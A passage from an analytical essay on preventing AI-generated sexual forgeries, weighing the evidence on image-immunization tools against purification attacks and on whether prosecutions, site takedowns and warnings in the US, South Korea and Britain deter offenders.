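An editor could fully satisfy one request in the experiment, for two cats on a couch, while ignoring the photograph, but someone forging a picture of Jessica Guistolise needs it to look like her. A year later, Tang and Bharati measured how closely edited pictures resembled the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity after one edit averaged 0.73 without protection and 0.45 with PhotoGuard. These figures are a rough guide for faces, because the test pictures also included paintings and objects. Together, the two experiments suggest that the abuser often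 gets the scene he asked for with a less recognisable person in it, which for a sexual forgery is a partial success for the defence.

### Which tests used current software

Most of these experiments used generators that few people would choose today.

| Test | Protection | Generator or editor |
|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | PhotoGuard | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Hönig and colleagues, 2024 | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
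| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | PhotoGuard, Mist, Glaze | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Pleimling and colleagues, 2026 | UnGANable and Mist, among others | StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, after cleaning by newer models |
| Tang and Bharati, 2026 | PhotoGuard, Mist and two others | InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Nasery and colleagues, 2026 | PhotoGuard and several later methods | GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Grok Imagine |
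| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | DiE-VL and four rivals | Step1X-Edit, Qwen-Image-Edit |

Testing on old generators mostly gives the protections an advantage, because PhotoGuard, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth were designed against early versions of Stable Diffusion. Protections that fail there are unlikely to do better on other generators. The two tests on recent editors come from teams promoting their own protections. Nobody appears to have published an independent test that runs strong purification against SPIN or DiE-VL and then uses a current editor, so the claim that the newest methods survive an adaptive attacker is untested.

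### One unprotected photograph

Even a perfect perturbation protects only the photographs that carry it. Suppose 40 photos of Ruiz are public and each has a 95 percent chance of being immunized. The chance that all 40 are is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

so there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is not, and on average there will be two. At 99 percent coverage, the chance that all 40 carry the perturbation is still only 67 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, 99.7 percent of the photos would need immunizing.

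The calculation assumes that each photo is missed independently. In practice, unprotected photos come in groups, because an old account, a friend's album or a school website is protected either entirely or not at all. Some people are therefore more likely to have every photo protected, while others have whole albums exposed. A detector like the one Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built could also pick out the unprotected photos.

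How much one unprotected photo matters depends on what the abuser is doing. They need only one to edit an image, but training a model on a person's face takes several, and Anti-DreamBooth lost most of its effect once half of them were unprotected. For face recognition, a single unprotected photo was enough to defeat the protections that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested.

Protection can also fail on individual photos. Suppose 95 percent of Ruiz's photos are protected, SPIN blocks 85 percent of edits to those photos, and an abuser picks a photo of Ruiz at random. His first attempt has about an 81 percent chance of failing (0.95 × 0.85). If he tries ten different photos and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only about 12 percent. These figures assume that he uses an editor SPIN was built for and does not try purification.

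### Whether raising the cost is enough

The gap between 81 and 12 percent is both the strongest argument for immunization and its main weakness. If most abusers act on impulse and give up when the first picture comes out wrong, the extra effort that Salman and colleagues hoped to require could prevent most of the harm, even if a determined person got through.

The Glaze Project made a similar argument in its reply to Hönig and colleagues. It compared protection tools to anti-virus software and spam filters, which are useful even though neither is future-proof. It increased resistance in version 2.1 and said artists would update their tools and protect their pictures again. On its main page, the project accepts that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and describes it as help for artists while slower legal efforts take hold.

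The comparison with anti-virus software fails because of a problem that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised. An anti-virus update protects the same computer from then on, but a new version of Glaze doesn't protect copies that people have already saved. Artists can at least protect their new work with the latest version, and their style may change. But a person's face looks much the same in old and new photographs.

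The Glaze Project's other reply is that purification damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and images with strong contrast. That was a fair point about the 2024 methods, but Pleimling and colleagues found that OpenAI's image model, GPT Image 1, produced cleaned faces that scored higher for quality than the protected originals. A higher-quality face doesn't necessarily match the right person, though. When they gave that model the faces that the best open model had failed to restore, the overall share of matches rose by less than one percentage point.

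Designers can also prepare for purification by including it in their search for a perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues did with compression. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable on 17 pictures whose protection they had already removed once. With the cleaning model built into the search, cleaning still worked on 83 percent of the pictures. A second protection tested this way did no better. Two attempts by the people who designed the attack don't prove that the approach can't work, but nobody appears to have shown that it works against a strong generator.

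Hönig et al. and Radiya-Dixit et al. also worry about false security, since people who trust a weak protection may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. The risk is real for an artist or a teenager who relies on such a tool. It would be smaller if a social network immunized every upload without advertising it, because people would have no new reason to post.

There is very little evidence on how abusers would react to immunization, because no large network immunizes photographs. In 2023, the year its tool launched, the Glaze Project gave a presentation showing attempts to bypass it "in the wild", including an attempt to imitate a protected painting by the artist Karla Ortiz. The presentation does not show how many users gave up instead. Enthusiasts who train models on a favourite artist may also be more persistent than a boy with a nudification app.

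The evidence is mixed on how much effort people will put into making sexual forgeries. Grok's users only had to type a short request, and the large number of images that followed suggests that many people choose the easiest method. But the Lancaster boys kept going for months, and xAI accuses some of its users of deliberately evading its safeguards.

However, casual users may not have to remove the protection themselves. A nudification site loses customers if its pictures come out blurred, so its operator has a commercial reason to remove the perturbation from every upload automatically. Pleimling and colleagues' results suggest that this would take one extra pass through a freely available model. Users would then get past the protection without knowing it was there. Immunization would still hinder people who use an ordinary editor directly, at least until the editor's developer changed the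 model.

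## Whether legal penalties deter people who make fabricated images

If a nudification site can strip the protective perturbation from every photograph its customers upload, prevention depends largely on whether those customers are willing to use the site. Supporters of criminal penalties expect the threat of punishment to stop some of them. A penalty may be worth having even if it deters nobody, because a conviction gives the victim public recognition and prison keeps the offender away from her. But it can help a girl whose photograph nobody has altered yet only by deterring people.

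### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a person commits an offence if

b > p · s

where b is what he expects to gain, p is the chance of punishment as he sees it, and s is how bad the punishment would be for him. Suppose a man thinks he runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of two years in prison. On average he stands to lose about 18 hours of freedom. Congress could double that figure by raising the sentence to four years, and the police could double it by catching twice as many people.

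The two changes have the same effect in the formula, but a 2013 research review by Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that the risk of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Nagin found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences adds much deterrence. Few people know the maximum sentence for a given crime, and people who don't expect to get caught have no reason to look it up.

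Most of Nagin's evidence on certainty comes from visible policing, such as extra patrols in high-crime areas. Someone making fabricated images at home doesn't see those patrols, so his idea of the risk comes from the news and from what has happened to people he knows. In *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report on sexual forgeries for South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, 백 and 박 (2025) write that offenders there used to be sure that the police would never catch them and that any punishment would be light. They had some reason to believe this. In 2023 the police suspended 38 percent of their investigations into sexual forgeries, compared with 11 percent for digital sex crimes in general. Of 87 people prosecuted between June 2020 and June 2024, 24 went to prison and 34 received suspended sentences.

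### The first American cases

In January 2025 a woman told the police in Hilliard, Ohio, that someone was sending her and her mother threats and nude images of her, some real and some fabricated. Two days later officers questioned James Strahler, a friend who had been consoling her about the messages, and he admitted sending them, according to Beck's article *Fake Images and Real Victims* in the newsletter Court Watch. Prosecutors charged him with misdemeanours. Ohio had no law against sexual blackmail at the time, a detective told A&E Crime + Investigation for *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*.

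Strahler continued after this first arrest. He left jail under an order not to contact the woman, but in April her co-workers began to receive the images, according to the police affidavit described in Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). The police seized his phone, found that he was targeting other women too, and warned him to stop, but he did not. Officers arrested him again on 12 June, and federal prosecutors took over the case.

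On 7 April 2026 Strahler became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women and posted more than 700 images to a website for child abuse material, some made with the faces of boys from his community. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported.

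Strahler's 15-year sentence is weak evidence of what the Act adds. Publishing a forgery carries at most three years, so most of the sentence must come from his other crimes, and the Act became law only 24 days before his second arrest. A quick arrest, a criminal charge and a court order did not stop Strahler, who was determined to continue. The case also shows how easily the police can find a harasser whom the victim knows.

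Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced two more cases on 20 May 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, they allege that since the day the Act became law, a 51-year-old man in New Jersey had posted at least 360 albums of sexual forgeries showing about 90 women, and a 20-year-old in Texas had posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Beck reports that the FBI matched the older man's profile picture on the site to his motor-vehicle records, so he had apparently done little to hide his identity.

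If the allegations are true, a new federal criminal law did not deter either man for a year. But prosecutions involve only people the law failed to deter. Someone who read about the Act and deleted his account doesn't appear in any court record, so convictions can't show how many people stopped.

Courts already impose long prison sentences when the victims are children. In July 2026 a judge in Iowa sentenced a 20-year-old to 15 years for cyberstalking and receiving child pornography, after he made or obtained sexual images of 13 minors (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). An Ohio man received 14 years for distributing child abuse images and using AI to alter pictures of children he knew, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. Neither sentence depended on the Take It Down Act. If long sentences were enough to deter people, fabricated images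 of children should already be rare.

Elizabeth Jaffe, a law professor, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the publicity around Strahler would deter others. Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College agreed that somebody "might think twice", but said the behaviour is too common for federal prosecutors to take every case. Judging by Nagin's findings, Wandt's reservation matters more than the publicity.

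### South Korea's crackdown

South Korea has done more than any other country to raise the risk of arrest. In August 2024, after the scandal over Telegram chat rooms, police began an intensive crackdown, and the National Assembly passed its stricter law that autumn. The table shows the reports to police that 백 and 박 collected alongside the number of times the media regulator asked a service to remove or block a sexual forgery.

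| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 |
| Requests to remove or block | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,107 |

Reports fell quickly at first, from 17.6 a day in one week of September 2024 to 2.9 a day in late October, according to Yonhap (2024). This drop may not show deterrence, because September was the height of the scandal, when victims who had kept quiet for months came forward together. The October rate was also still higher than the 1.85 reports a day that The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives for the period before the crackdown.

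The fall did not last. Between November 2024 and October 2025 the police recorded 1,827 sexual forgery crimes, or five a day, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). They solved 1,462 and arrested 1,438 people. According to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025), police accused 556 teenagers in the first eight months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

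These figures do not prove that the crackdown failed. Victims are more likely to report a crime when they think the police will act, and the new law made viewing a crime, so police could count viewers as offenders. The tools also became easier to use in the same months, so the Korean figures might have risen faster without the crackdown. In Japan, which had no comparable scandal, police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026).

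South Korean police arrested 419 suspects from January to July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, which summarises a Korean newspaper. That is about 60 a month, down from 120 a month in the year to October 2025. The drop may be the first sign that fewer people are offending, but it may equally reflect less police effort or a narrower definition of the crime, since the earlier figure included crimes under the child-protection law.

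Punishment is less certain when foreign companies don't give police the data they request. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to 58 percent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which police forces help each other obtain electronic evidence.

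### Britain

British courts have imposed some long sentences, also mostly for related crimes. In April 2025 a judge in Essex jailed a 26-year-old man for five years for posting fabricated sexual images of 20 women he knew, along with their personal details, on a forum that celebrated rape. Most of the charges were for harassment.

Police in England and Wales charged a suspect in only 4 percent of the intimate-image offences they recorded between January 2019 and July 2022, according to records the charity Refuge requested from police forces. Nearly all of those offences must have involved real images, where the victim usually knows who had the picture. The offence of creating a fabricated intimate image took effect only in February 2026, too recently for useful figures.

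Statistics may not improve on their own. When asked how many minors had committed deepfake offences, the Police Service of Northern Ireland replied that it held the information but that extracting it would cost too much (*Offences by Minors Involving Deepfake Content (2024–2025)*).

### What surveys can show

Police figures reflect reporting and police effort as well as offending. Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. In 2024, Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Australia and South Korea. It found that 2.2 percent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8 percent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it. People reported both even in countries with specific laws against it, and the researchers concluded that laws alone do not deter enough.

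That conclusion is reasonable if it means that laws have not ended the abuse, but the survey cannot rule out that they have reduced it. With about 1,600 respondents in each country, 1.8 percent is roughly 30 people, and chance alone could put a country's result anywhere between about 1.2 and 2.5 percent. The survey could easily miss the effect of a law that cut offending by a third. Countries may also pass laws because they have a serious problem, which would make the laws look useless or even harmful. Some respondents may have offended before their country had a law. Shultz's comparison of European parliamentarians has the same weaknesses.

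Later surveys do not show whether legal penalties deter people. A 2026 survey led by RMIT University found a victimisation rate of 7 percent, three times the earlier figure, but the researchers asked different questions in fewer countries. In 2025 the child-protection group Thorn reported that 2 percent of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 admitted to making a deepfake nude of someone else. None of these surveys has asked the same questions before and after a new law.

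American states passed their laws in different years, so a better test would compare the change in offending in states that had just passed a law with the change in states that had not. Nobody appears to have published such a study on sexual forgeries, probably because it would need yearly figures for each state that don't depend on whether victims go to the police.

### A rough estimate of the risk

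The best available figures allow a crude estimate of the risk of arrest in South Korea. If 1.8 percent of its roughly 44 million adults have ever made or shared a sexual forgery, as in the ten-country survey, that is about 790,000 people. With 1,438 arrests in a year, each would have about a one-in-550 chance of arrest per year.

The true chance of arrest is probably higher. Some people tick boxes carelessly in any large online survey, and if 1 percent of respondents did so, they could account for much of the 1.8 percent. Many who answered honestly will have offended once, years ago. If only a tenth of the 790,000 were active in a given year, the chance rises to one in 55. On the other hand, many of those arrested were under 18 and the survey covered only adults, so the estimate overstates the risk to adults.

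The removal figures suggest a similarly low risk of being caught. In 2024 the regulator made 24 removal requests for every report to the police. If each request concerned a different offence, victims reported 4 percent of offences, and since police solved 80 percent of reported cases, the chance of being caught for any one offence was about 3 percent. One person can post hundreds of images, so the chance per person could be considerably higher. In the country that polices this crime hardest, a yearly risk between 0.2 percent and a few percent seems plausible.

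The risk is much lower in the United States, at least under federal law. The same survey rate would mean about 4.8 million American adults. Even if only a tenth of them were active, the three federal defendants Beck found in the Act's first 14 months would be one in 160,000. States also bring cases, but nobody seems to publish a total. If states had prosecuted 1,000 adults in that time, the chance would still have been about one in 480.

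These averages combine cases with very different risks of getting caught. A man who sends fakes to his former girlfriend's co-workers is likely to get caught, because she can guess who he is and has reason to call the police. The risk is almost zero for someone who posts fakes of actresses to a foreign forum under a false name. Teenagers who show fakes to friends fall in between, since any of those friends may tell a parent.

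Under Becker's formula, South Korea's increase in the maximum sentence from five years to seven has the same effect as raising the chance of arrest from one in 550 to one in 390. More investigators could probably raise the chance of arrest that much, and according to Nagin's findings, that would deter more people than the longer sentence. South Korea has also allowed undercover investigations when the victims are adults, which could make members of a chat room wonder whether another member is a police officer.

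### Closing the sites

Even if a law deters no individual user, it can also reduce the abuse by targeting the companies that host, advertise and process payments for these sites. There are far fewer of these companies than users, and they have assets and reputations to lose.

The main example is MrDeepfakes, a site where users had watched videos more than 1.5 billion times and customers paid for custom forgeries through a forum. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. About a week later, the site announced that it could not continue because a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and it had lost data. Days after that, journalists named a Canadian hospital pharmacist as one of the people behind the site. The provider's identity is unknown, so nobody can tell whether it withdrew because of the Act, the journalists' inquiries or something else.

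Before then, fear of the law had not driven users off the site. Australia's online safety regulator had ordered one user to take down his fabricated images of prominent Australian women, and he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. In September 2025 an Australian court fined him A$343,500.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the closure and the Act together reduced the abuse. On each of three other forums, they compared activity in the section for sexual forgeries with a mix of the forum's other pornographic sections, weighted to closely match the forgery section's activity before May 2025. If people had lost interest or become afraid, activity in the forgery section should then have fallen relative to the mix. Instead, users shared and requested more forgeries, and some forums gained new contributors.

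This is the best before-and-after evidence available, and it suggests that users moved to other forums. It does not show that total activity stayed the same, because some former users of MrDeepfakes may have given up while those who moved made the other forums busier. The study also cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure. Its data end seven months before Strahler's conviction, so they cover the announcement of a penalty but not its enforcement.

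In June 2026 American officials seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of forged nude images, after a tip from the Italian police. They passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, and the French police arrested a man in Nice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. It should be harder to bring the site back without its operator and domains, but nobody has yet measured where its visitors went.

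Traffic to nudification sites shows no clear fall, although the counts are hard to compare because they cover different sites and one measures visits rather than visitors. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers had 24 million visitors in September 2023. San Francisco's city attorney said that the 16 sites he sued had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The audit of 85 sites that Ding and colleagues cite found about 18.5 million visitors a month in early 2025.

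Some of the trade has moved to apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and the companies removed many of them. In July the city attorney wrote to both companies again, about 13 apps, according to Beck. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, called the trade "a bit of a hydra" because other services are always ready to replace one that closes. Sites often buy several web addresses in advance.

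Preventing crime in one place does not always move it elsewhere. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects in 2009 and found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their observations. In about as many, crime also fell nearby. Displacement may be more common with fabricated images, because moving to another website is easier than moving to another street.

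A closer comparison is the market for "booters", cheap services that knock a website or a rival gamer offline. Like nudification sites, they require no skill and attract teenagers. Ben Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge studied five years of attacks and reported in 2019 that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single service reduced attacks briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the closure of many services cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. If sexual forgeries follow the same pattern, closing one site at a time will achieve little. Closing many together might reduce the abuse for a few months, so the authorities would have to keep doing it.

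### Teenagers and warnings

Yonhap reported that 81 percent of the suspects South Korean police had caught in fabricated-image cases by late October 2024 were teenagers. That figure includes children under 14, who made up 15 percent of all suspects and are too young for criminal punishment. An American lawyer who handles such cases told Michigan Public that in most of them both the victims and the offenders were between 14 and 16.

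Experts disagree about whether young people who make these images understand that it is a serious crime. Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator in Seoul, told a forum covered by The Korea Times that many young suspects see it as entertainment among friends and say they did not realise it was a serious offence. 백 and 박 argue from a government survey that teenagers already know it is a crime and understand the harm. Both could be right, since suspects have good reason to plead ignorance and the survey followed months of news about the scandal. Teenagers who know it is a crime may still not expect to get caught. When asked what would prevent the abuse, 85.5 percent of the pupils surveyed chose education and 79.8 percent chose quick and certain punishment.

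Prosecuting a teenager may not stop him from offending again. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined 29 experiments covering more than 7,000 young people and found that those who went through the juvenile courts reoffended at least as often as those who were released or sent to other programmes. Most had committed ordinary offences such as theft, and the experiments did not measure whether prosecution deterred other teenagers. The 59 girls in Lancaster might see anything short of a court case as proof that nobody took them seriously.

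Warnings cost less than prosecutions and reach people before they offend. From December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young men who looked for booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee, that using them was illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. In an experiment, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues set up a fake website that offered Australian men free pornography in return for sexual images of women. Men who saw a warning that sharing such images might be illegal, or that the police could trace them, were less likely to go ahead.

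A search engine could show the same kind of message to anyone looking for a nudification tool, and an app store or a general-purpose image generator could show it when someone requests such a tool or image. The warning about tracing would need to be true often enough for people to believe it. Nobody appears to have tried this with fabricated sexual images, but it would be easy to test by showing the message to a random half of users.

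The evidence for school lessons is weaker. 백 and 박 want schools to teach pupils how to act as bystanders, for example by refusing to pass a picture on, instead of treating them as possible victims or offenders. In 2019, Heather Kettrey and colleagues reviewed experiments with similar programmes against sexual assault. Participants intervened more often afterwards, but the programmes did not reduce the number who committed assaults. Bystanders may matter more with fabricated images, because a boy who makes them usually shows them to friends.

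Those friends and the school can also respond almost every time, which a federal prosecutor cannot. The Asia Business Daily reported that a South Korean school ordered a pupil to transfer in 2026 after he allegedly made fake sexual images of three classmates. The families said the Lancaster school did little after the first tip.
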